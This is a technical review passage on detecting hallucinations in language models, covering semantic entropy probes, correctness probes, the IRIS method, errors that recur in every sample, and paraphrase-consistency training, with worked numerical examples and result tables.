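Suppose a model answers the question about the 1948 Winter Olympics with "Switzerland" seven times, "Norway" twice and "Austria" once. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80. If all ten answers are "Switzerland", they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers of "Norway" would also give 0, because the calculation doesn't take into account which answer is correct.

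This version of the formula only counts answers. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its words, but those probabilities are not available for many commercial models.

### From entropy to a label

To get a weak label, Kossen and colleagues split the training questions into a low-entropy and a high-entropy class. They choose the threshold that minimises

Σ_low (*Hⱼ* − mean_low)² + Σ_high (*Hⱼ* − mean_high)²,

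so that the entropies in each class lie as close as possible to the class average.

The label of a question therefore depends on the other questions in the training set. For example, if four questions have entropies of 0, 0.33 (nine answers against one), 0.80 (the 7-2-1 split) and 2.30, the best threshold lies between 0.80 and 2.30, where the sum is 0.33, and the 7-2-1 question gets the label "low". If the model had answered the last question the same way every time, the entropies would be 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.80. The best threshold would lie between 0.33 and 0.80, and the 7-2-1 question would get the label "high".

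For the probe's input, the model writes one more answer, this time always choosing the most probable next token. Kossen and colleagues record the activations *h* in one layer at a single token, either the last token of the answer or the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. The probe is a logistic regression, which estimates

P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

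and learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from the labels. No step uses a correct answer. The questions came from datasets that include answers, but the probe would train just as well on questions that nobody has answered.

Activations contain a good deal of information about entropy. On short answers by four models, the probes predicted the high or low class with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse from the question alone. Some of the highest values arise because BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, has many yes-no questions. These leave little room for different meanings, so a probe can predict low entropy by recognising the type of question.

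A further experiment suggests that the probes don't depend only on such cues. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, although the probe was trained without passages.

### Comparison with probes trained on correctness

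The natural alternative is a correctness probe, the same logistic regression trained on labels that mark the model's answer as right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues labelled short answers by their word overlap with the reference and used GPT-4 to label full-sentence answers. They tested both kinds of probe against these labels, so the usual flaws of reference-based labels affect the results.

When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the two kinds of probe performed about equally. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On datasets the probes had not seen, the entropy probe did better in every case.

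| Model and type of answer | Lead of the entropy probe in AUROC on new datasets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 0.105 | 0.035 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 0.079 | 0.030 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | 0.077 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3-70B, full sentence | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| Llama-2-70B, full sentence | 0.022 | 0.004 |

Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly still did better than either probe.

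Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the better transfer. One is that uncertainty is a state of the model and should be easy to read from its activations, whereas correctness depends on facts outside the model and on noisy labels. In support, they note that their probes predicted entropy with a higher AUROC than the correctness probes predicted correctness. However, that comparison used data similar to the probes' training data, so it doesn't show that entropy is also easier to predict on unfamiliar data.

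The other explanation is that a correctness probe learns peculiarities of its training set, for instance that the model is usually right about a certain field. This seems likely, but the yes-no questions in BioASQ show that an entropy probe can learn such peculiarities too.

Later work mostly supports the finding that correctness probes transfer badly. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the AUROC of a correctness probe falls from 0.87 on familiar data to 0.62 on new data. The results in *No Answer Needed* (2025) are more encouraging. A correctness signal learned on TriviaQA transferred to other datasets better than competing methods did, though none of the methods could predict success on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

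In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of correctness probes depends heavily on how varied their training data is. Probes trained on a single dataset had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, while joint training on several datasets raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. This makes the results of Kossen and colleagues harder to interpret, because they describe their training split inconsistently. According to their main text, they trained on one dataset and tested on the rest, but according to a figure caption, they trained on all datasets but one. If they trained on only one, the correctness probes may have lost the comparison partly because their training data was too narrow.

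In newer comparisons on familiar data, probes trained on correctness labels do better than entropy probes. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, trained both kinds of probe for seven small models. On TriviaQA, the correctness probe had an average AUROC of 0.771 and the entropy probe 0.759. The gap was wider on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, at 0.679 to 0.628. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, the entropy probe scores 0.017 to 0.104 lower than SAPLMA, the supervised probe, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

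The same work tested answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. On these, the entropy probe scored close to chance, at 0.493 and 0.534 for two Llama models, while SAPLMA scored 0.647 and 0.637. Poor performance on long answers is expected because two long texts rarely entail each other in full, so nearly every question would look uncertain. A single entropy value also cannot show which of many facts the model is unsure about.

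A detector published as a "semantic entropy probe" may have been trained on correctness labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, fits its version directly to labels of correct and hallucinated answers, so its scores for that detector do not show how well training without labels works.

### Uncertainty and falsehood

The probe has learned to predict whether a particular model's answers to a question would vary. This is evidence about whether the answers are true, but it doesn't measure truth directly. A model can give the same false answer in every sample (a self-consistent error), and its most frequent answer can be correct even when its samples disagree. In the 7-2-1 example, the most frequent answer, "Switzerland", is correct, but the entropy of 0.80 may still put the question in the high-entropy class.

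Semantic entropy is also a property of the question, not of any one answer. "Switzerland" and "Norway" both score 0.80 because they come from the same ten samples. A probe that reads only the question has to score them equally, and a probe that reads the answer still trains on a label that would be the same for either. An entropy probe is therefore poorly suited to choosing between two candidate answers, and it has no obvious way to judge an answer that a different model wrote.

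Cho and colleagues found this limit on TruthfulQA when they compared true and false answers to the same question. Correctness probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 across eleven models, while probes trained on stand-ins for entropy failed to separate them. On ordinary questions, correctness probes and semantic entropy performed equally well. They used answers from the datasets, so their figures for correctness probes do not apply directly to answers that a model writes freely.

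Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with the score of a correctness probe on the same questions, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.34 to 0.54. Which one detected errors better depended on the model. For Llama-3.2-3B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 and the probe 0.813. For Qwen3-4B, the probe did better, with 0.888 compared with 0.844 for entropy.

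For Qwen, many right and many wrong answers had an entropy of exactly zero, so entropy could not rank them against each other. The correctness probe gave these answers different risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. Combining the two scores usually beat entropy alone, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. However, the combination needs labelled answers, which sampling was meant to replace.

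### Predicting the whole spread of answers

The self-distillation method of Phillips, Wu and colleagues keeps more of the information in the samples. For each training question, the model generates 32 answers, and a second program turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. A small network, called the student, reads the model's activations at the end of the question and learns to predict where their vectors will lie. It outputs a probability density *q* made up of several bell-shaped curves.

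They measure the spread with −ln ∫ *q*(*z*)² d*z*, a relative of semantic entropy. For groups of answers, the integral becomes a sum. In the 7-2-1 example, the sum is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random fall into the same group, and −ln 0.54 is about 0.62.

The student detected hallucinations about as well as a direct measurement of the spread of the 32 vectors, with an AUROC of 0.708 against 0.699 on TriviaQA and 0.623 against 0.647 on MMLU. The simpler entropy probe did better than the student on both datasets, at 0.759 and 0.628. But the student can also score a particular answer by how probable it is under *q*, whereas entropy is the same for all answers to a question. This score measures how typical an answer is of the model, so a misconception that the model often repeats would score well.

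*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses entropy probes in a hallucination detector for systems that look up documents before answering. Part of the detector's score is the change in predicted entropy across a layer that stores factual knowledge. Wang reports 3% to 10% higher accuracy than the detector SEReDeEP builds on.

### When two answers count as the same

All these labels depend on the program that compares two answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that computing semantic entropy is a form of clustering, so the score is only as good as the grouping. Two-way entailment can be too strict, as it was with the launch dates of the television service.

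Suppose a model answers the Olympics question with "Switzerland" six times and "St. Moritz, Switzerland" four times. All ten answers agree on the country, which was the fact asked for, but two-way entailment splits them into two groups, so the entropy is 0.67 instead of 0. If the question had been which town held the games, the difference would have mattered. A good test of equivalence therefore has to consider the question as well as the answers.

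Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that this comparison is the main weakness of sampling-based methods. They tested existing models on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." General-purpose similarity models made the opposite mistake, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs of contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact.

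As a replacement, Hoche and colleagues trained a model that reads the question together with one answer and turns them into a vector. Two answers count as equivalent if the product of their vectors exceeds 0.5. Each training example consists of two correct answers to a question, *a* and *p*, and an incorrect one, *n*. The loss is

max(0, *s*(*a*, *n*) − *s*(*a*, *p*) + 0.2),

where *s* is the similarity. It reaches zero once the correct answers are closer to each other than to the incorrect one by a margin of at least 0.2. If the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.8 and the incorrect one has a similarity of 0.7 to *a*, the loss is 0.1 and training continues to push them apart.

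The new test of equivalence raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of models and datasets, some of which involved questions about images. Hoche and colleagues also used the test in other measures of disagreement, and performance improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. The sampled answers and the formulas stayed the same, so the improvement comes from the new test. Leaving the question out of the input lowered the best method's average from 0.759 to 0.742.

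The size of the gain probably depends on the setup. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.577 to 0.840, but Phillips and colleagues averaged 0.804 there with ordinary entailment, though on different models. Ordinary entailment seems to have done unusually badly on the answers Hoche and colleagues sampled, perhaps because those answers varied more in length.

The new test also depends indirectly on human-written answers, because Hoche and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with a reference answer from NQ Open to find out which were correct. They describe the training as weak supervision from the variety of a model's own outputs, with no annotations of which answers mean the same. After training, the test needs no references and can group false answers that agree, as semantic entropy requires.

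Their main experiments do not include a probe trained on the improved entropies, but the old test's errors may well be systematic. If entailment regularly splits wordy answers into separate groups, the high-entropy label partly reflects wordiness, and a probe can learn to predict wordiness as well as uncertainty.

### IRIS and the model's stated confidence

Uncertainty can also serve as a label without repeated sampling. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, introduced IRIS, which prompts a model for its confidence that a statement is true. The statement can come from a person or another model, so IRIS can evaluate texts that an entropy probe cannot.

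Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct receives a statement, reasons step by step about whether it is correct, and ends with a probability, which is used as the weak label. The probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers. Its input is the final-layer activation vector at the last token of the model's reasoning. Srey and colleagues considered deriving the label from the token probabilities of the reasoning, but found the stated probability better calibrated.

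Two features of the training are meant to limit the harm from wrong labels. The first replaces the label *y* with a mixture of the label and the probe's current prediction *p*:

*t* = *βy* + (1 − *β*)*p*.

If *β* is 0.8, the model's stated confidence is 0.9 and the probe predicts 0.4, the new target is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.80. The second is an additional loss term that swaps the prediction and the target, so that the probe is penalized less for disagreeing with a label that may be wrong. Both should help with scattered errors, which conflict with what the probe learns from the other examples. They can do little about systematic errors, because a probe that has learned such an error also predicts it.

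Srey and colleagues tested IRIS on about 6,300 simple factual statements (True-False), about 3,800 ChatGPT responses to difficult questions (HaluEval2) and about 3,600 continuations of Wikipedia articles (HELM). They trained on 80% of each topic and tested on the rest, and reported accuracy instead of AUROC.

| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's verdict after step-by-step reasoning | 87.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
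| CCS | 63.2 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| IRIS | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Same probe and input, trained on true labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

IRIS was the best of the methods that use no labels on all three datasets, beating the next best by 2.8, 4.6 and 6.3 percentage points. (Srey and colleagues report these as relative improvements of 3.2%, 7.0% and 10.2%.) IRIS also did better than the verdicts of the model that supplied its labels. A probe can surpass its labels if many of their errors are random, but the activations may also contain information that the model's verdicts do not reflect.

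The probes in the last two rows of the table differ only in their labels, and using the weak labels lowers the score by less than one point on True-False, 6.2 points on HaluEval2 and 9.4 points on HELM. The drop is small where Llama already judges statements well and much larger where it judges them poorly, which is where a separate judge would be most useful.

Some individual results are hard to interpret because accuracy depends on how many statements are true. On the open-domain part of HaluEval2, IRIS, SAPLMA and the probe trained on true labels all scored 93.22%, which corresponds to 55 correct verdicts out of 59. Three judges could easily get the same score if each gave almost every response the more common verdict.

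Transfer between topics was uneven. A probe trained on statements about cities scored 10.5 points lower on continuations written by the Falcon model than a probe trained on such continuations, while a probe trained on education questions gained 6.0 points on biomedical ones.

IRIS and semantic entropy both use a model's uncertainty, but they may disagree about which questions are uncertain. Chen and colleagues compared semantic entropy with P(True), a score that, like the label in IRIS, comes from asking a model whether an answer is correct. From a set of science questions, they listed the 10% that each method rated most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B. Only 8% of the questions on either list were on both, so each list shared about 15% of its questions with the other. Two random lists would share about 10%.

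## Errors a model repeats in every sample

Labelling answers by sample agreement marks every self-consistent error as true. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted these errors in models of different sizes and measured how well existing detectors catch them.

### Counting repeated errors

Tan and colleagues have the model answer once at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, and then draw 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers mean the same by the two-way entailment test, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. They use Llama-3.1-70B to label answers as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. They checked 300 of these labels by hand and disagreed with one.

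The number of errors repeated in every sample depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a one-token answer is wrong with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples are wrong with probability 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.04. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, and the probability that all 15 samples are wrong to 0.40. Some self-consistent errors therefore come from models that assign the right answer a substantial probability, and sampling at a temperature of 1, as Kossen and colleagues do, would expose many of them. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that errors where the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2 make up a growing share of errors as models get larger.

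The models were nine instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1 to 70 billion), and the questions came from SciQ and TriviaQA. As model size increased, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

### What the trend does to the labels

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and the model repeated 60 of those across samples. Suppose a larger model makes the same 60 repeated errors but only 60 inconsistent ones instead of 240, because it answers the other 180 questions correctly. Suppose also that it still repeats 90% of its right answers.

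| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers labelled "true" | 630 | 792 |
| Right answers labelled "false" | 70 | 88 |
| Wrong answers labelled "true" | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers labelled "false" | 240 | 60 |
| Share of errors labelled "true" | 20% | 50% |
| Share of "true" labels that are wrong | 9% | 7% |
| Share of "false" labels that are wrong | 23% | 59% |
| AUROC of the labelling rule | 0.85 | 0.70 |

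The "true" labels become slightly more accurate, so a developer who checks only those would see an improvement. But the rule now misses half the errors, and most of the answers it labels "false" are right. A judge trained on these labels learns more about which right answers change between samples than about which answers are wrong. Even if the larger model repeated every right answer, the rule's AUROC would reach only 0.75.

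### Evidence from newer models

Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024. Later work found repeated errors in newer models too, though how common they are varies a lot. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 97.4% of 77 questions from an official law school admission test, and that the leading models' few errors recurred in all five samples. But on a larger set of 1,037 questions, a majority vote over five samples corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answer wrong, so some of its errors do not recur in every sample. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that three further samples all supported the wrong answer for four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet.

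*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller test of Claude models with ten samples per question, the corresponding error rates were 43% for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. The strongest model in each family gave the most consistent answers but was not the most accurate.

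These rates probably overstate the problem for open questions. Requiring 80% of samples to agree is a weaker condition than requiring all of them to agree, and samples can agree on a multiple-choice answer because the model tends to pick the option in a certain position. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, though the test used only 48 questions.

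A more controlled comparison comes from Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem in each mode and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *nₐ* the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. If a model answers "12" four times and "15" once, and both are wrong, *C* is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

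Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, *C* rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model. *C* also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems on which both modes had made at least two errors, so the increase was not simply due to reasoning leaving only the hardest problems unsolved. The share of problems with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning thus made errors fewer but more uniform, as Tan and colleagues found with increasing model size.

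Agreement was still a good signal on MATH-500, where its AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. None of this newer work repeats the count of self-consistent errors across the sizes of one model family, so the evidence for a trend with size still comes from the 2024 models.

### How well detectors catch repeated errors

To compare the two kinds of error fairly, Tan and colleagues built two sets of answers for each model and dataset. The errors are all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The two sets match in their number of errors and their number of right answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

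| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Average token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.908 | 0.729 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows from its definition. An error repeated in every sample has zero entropy, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If a share *f* of the right answers has zero entropy, the AUROC is *f*/2, which can't exceed 0.5. A value of 0.461 corresponds to an *f* of about 92%. Across the four models that Tan and colleagues tested on both datasets, two of the eight values were slightly above 0.5. This is possible if the ten samples used to compute the entropy are not the ones used to identify the error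 as self-consistent.

The probe's fall from 0.925 to 0.792 is more informative, because the definition does not require it. For the self-consistent set, the probe was trained on labelled answers in which every error was self-consistent, so it did not lack examples. A likely explanation is that a probe can catch many inconsistent errors by detecting uncertainty, which helps little when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset lost between 0.064 and 0.135 across the four models. They stayed well above chance, however, so the activations contain some information that separates self-consistent errors from right answers.

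*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". That is too strong for a probe trained on labelled errors, but it describes exactly what an entropy probe is trained to do. Tan and colleagues did not test an entropy probe. If one predicted semantic entropy perfectly, it would have the same AUROC as semantic entropy on these errors, 0.461, and better training would only bring a probe closer to that figure.

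### Adding a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models often make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore pass the question and the first model's answer through a second model, the verifier, and train another probe on the verifier's activations. The final error score is

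*s* = (1 − λ)*s*_M + λ*s*_V,

where *s*_M comes from the probe on the answering model and *s*_V from the probe on the verifier. They choose the weight λ on validation data. The verifier only has to read the answer once, which takes much less computation than sampling new answers.

Using Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier raised the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866, but the gain on inconsistent errors was only 0.016. The verifier therefore helps most with the errors for which Llama's own activations are least useful.

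Part of this benefit may come from using a model that knows more. On self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825, and using the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model raised it to 0.869. The best λ was 1, so the combined score ignored the answering model. The small Llama-3.2-3B provides better evidence that two models' probes complement each other. Its probe alone scored 0.813, slightly below the answering model's, but combining the two raised the score to 0.845.

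No stronger verifier exists for the strongest available models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes transfer well between models but work better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. The 9.6% overlap may also be low partly because the 70-billion-parameter Llama makes fewer errors overall. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 GPQA questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance.

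The verifier's probe also needs labelled errors to train on. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids this by measuring how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. That score can flag a wrong answer that the first model repeats in every sample, as long as the second model does not share the mistake.

### Where repeated errors come from

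Tan and colleagues do not determine the causes but suggest two candidates: misconceptions that are common in the training data, and biases that a model acquires in supervised training. TruthfulQA is well suited to examining the first because its questions are about popular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on this benchmark. Average entropy was low for both correct answers (0.060) and incorrect ones (0.115). These results fit the first explanation but do not establish it, because nobody varied the training data.

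Misconceptions that are widespread in text should also mislead many models at once. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), 1,489 of 2,925 questions were missed by at least one of eight model settings, but only 10 were missed by all eight. These counts include errors of every kind, so they can't rule out shared misconceptions as a cause of the errors a model repeats in every sample.

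Training data can produce confident errors without containing anything false. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented profiles of 20,000 people and trained small language models on some of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as the city of birth, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose, all the detectors they tested, including entropy measures and probes, got worse at telling hallucinated answers from correct ones. A model that has learned the pattern can guess an unknown person's birthplace from the surname about as confidently as it recalls a fact. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not make them better at declining questions about unknown people.

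Wang and colleagues changed only the strength of the association, so their result is good causal evidence about confidence. Their evidence about repetition is weaker because it is correlational. They had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models answer factual questions ten times each. The answers agreed more often when the things named in the question and the answer tended to appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Other properties of well-known subjects could contribute to this correlation.

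Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied how such associations affect a probe. One of their examples is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city strongly associated with him. To identify such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated.

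For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The activations for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, which suggests that the model produces both through the same recall process. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular, so they may be especially common in everyday use. They do not necessarily recur in every sample, but they plausibly explain the fall that Tan and colleagues measured.

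The evidence on later training comes mainly from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*. They count an error as confident if the average probability of its tokens (a geometric mean) is at least 0.95. When they drew ten more answers for each confident error by the instruction-tuned models, 68.4% of the errors recurred every time. They also followed one Llama model through the stages of its training, using the same 22,267 questions:

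| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | 63 | 4% |
| After training on example answers | 258 | 8% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 852 | 13% |

The last column rises less steeply than the count because the model also gave many more confident correct answers at each stage. Still, a confident answer was about three times as likely to be wrong at the end as at the start.

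Huang and colleagues report that instruction tuning multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35 across five model families. Confident errors increase throughout their results, but the size of the increase is uncertain because their counts conflict. For Qwen3-8B, one table gives an increase from 50 to 1,768 and another from 92 to 924. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. Tan and colleagues, however, found that entropy detected inconsistent errors in instruction-tuned models with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. These results are hard to reconcile unless confident answers dominated the comparison.

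### The limits of learning from true statements

Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample, so examples of false statements have to come from another source, unless true statements alone are enough. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that true statements alone are not enough in general.

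Their setting has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector is given the list but not the identity of the actual world. It receives the true statements one by one, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, it outputs a guess about whether the model produces anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

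By the theorem, a detector can succeed for every world on the list if and only if an algorithm could identify the actual world from true statements alone. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when such identification is possible, and few infinite lists meet her conditions.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Let the statements be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world *n*, only the numbers up to *n* are true, and in one further world all numbers are true. The language model produces every number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 again and again until it guesses that the model hallucinates, as it eventually must in case this is world 1. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector makes that guess again, then 3, and so on. Every number appears in the end, so the sequence is also valid for the world where all numbers are true. In that world the model never hallucinates, yet the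 detector accuses it infinitely often. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with worlds that consist of the multiples of some number. That case is actually solvable, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually settles on the number, but the theorem does not depend on it.)

Detection becomes possible for every countable list if the detector receives all statements, true and false, with correct labels. It checks whether the model would produce any statement labelled false, and reports a hallucination once it finds one. Any falsehood the model would produce appears among the labelled statements after a finite number of steps.

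Both results concern what is possible with unlimited time and data, and neither includes prompts. The positive result also requires every false statement to appear eventually with the correct label, which no dataset can provide. The negative result rules out a detector that is eventually always right about whether a model hallucinates at all. It does not rule out a judge that ranks individual answers with an AUROC of 0.85, which is a much more modest goal.

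Disagreement between samples supplies negative labels, but they are unreliable. A single true statement labelled "false" is enough to make the procedure keep flagging an error-free model forever, and the larger model in the example above has 88 right answers labelled "false". Its 60 repeated errors cause the opposite failure, because they are never labelled "false". Karbasi and colleagues name detection with noisy negative examples as an open problem. A solution for random noise would not be enough here, because a self-consistent error tends to get the same wrong label each time the model answers the question again.

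## Training on paraphrased questions and claims

When a model is sampled repeatedly on one wording of a question, an error triggered by that wording can recur in every sample. In 2023, *SAC3* proposed rewording the question and checking whether the answer stays the same. Newer work uses paraphrases to train detectors, but still trains on ground-truth labels too.

### Rewording the question

A language model writes ten paraphrases of the original question, and a further prompt filters out any that change its meaning. The model under test answers each remaining question once. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original question and answer, and the hallucination score is the share of comparisons that do not match. The comparison needs the questions as well as the answers because "No" to "Is 3691 a prime number?" means the same as "Yes" to "Does 3691 have a factor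 other than 1 and itself?".

In one example, GPT-3.5 answered that 3691 is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13. Three further samples also said it is not prime, though one gave the factors as 7 and 19. But the model correctly answered yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or asked whether the number's only factors are itself and one. Resampling therefore gives the false answer a hallucination score of 0, while rewording the question gives it a score of 1.

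The table compares the two methods for GPT-3.5. (The full method also puts the questions to a second model.)

| Test questions | AUROC with ten samples | AUROC with ten rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Did this state have a US senator who attended this college? | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA (open questions) | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| NQ Open (open questions) | 0.705 | 0.772 |

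The first two results are less impressive than they look, because every number in the first set is prime and the true answer to every question in the second is "No". A model that answered yes to every reworded question about primes, whatever the number, would get a perfect AUROC without being able to recognise a prime. The open questions are better evidence, because people checked the model's own answers by hand. Rewording raised AUROC by about 0.07 on those questions.

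### Training with back-translated claims

In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases to train a detector, CCHD, which estimates the probability that a document supports a claim. Like WeCheck, CCHD tests faithfulness to a source, not truth in general.

The paraphrases come from back-translation. A program translates the document and the claim into French and then back into English, so "The firm cut 300 jobs in March" might become "In March, the company eliminated 300 positions". This needs no annotators, and because it happens only before training, the finished detector is as fast as one trained without paraphrases.

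Let *y* be the true label, 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. Let *p* be the detector's probability for the original text and *q* its probability for the paraphrase. The main objective is the classification loss, CE(*y*, *p*), which is −ln *p* for a supported claim and −ln(1 − *p*) for an unsupported one. Two constraints accompany it:

- The paraphrase constraint, *J*(*p*, *q*) ≤ ε₁, requires similar verdicts on the original and the paraphrase.
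- The label constraint, CE(*y*, *q*) ≤ ε₂, requires the verdict on the paraphrase to match the true label.

*J* is the Jeffreys divergence. The more common Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, but it gives different values in the two directions, and *J* is the average of both. For a verdict with two outcomes it simplifies to

*J* = ½ (*p* − *q*) (ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))).

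Suppose the document supports the claim, and the detector scores the original claim 0.9 and its paraphrase 0.6. Then *J* is ½ × 0.3 × 1.79, or 0.27. If the paraphrase had scored 0.8, *J* would be 0.04.

Training cannot enforce such constraints directly, so Lin and colleagues give each one a multiplier λ, which sets the price of breaking it. The detector minimises

CE(*y*, *p*) + λ₁(*J*(*p*, *q*) − ε₁) + λ₂(CE(*y*, *q*) − ε₂).

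After each step, a multiplier changes by 0.001 times the detector's excess over the tolerance ε, but never falls below zero. With zero tolerances and both multipliers at 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.51, or 0.50. The multipliers then rise to 0.50027 and 0.50051. A constraint's weight in the loss therefore grows gradually while the detector keeps violating it, and shrinks when the detector is below the tolerance.

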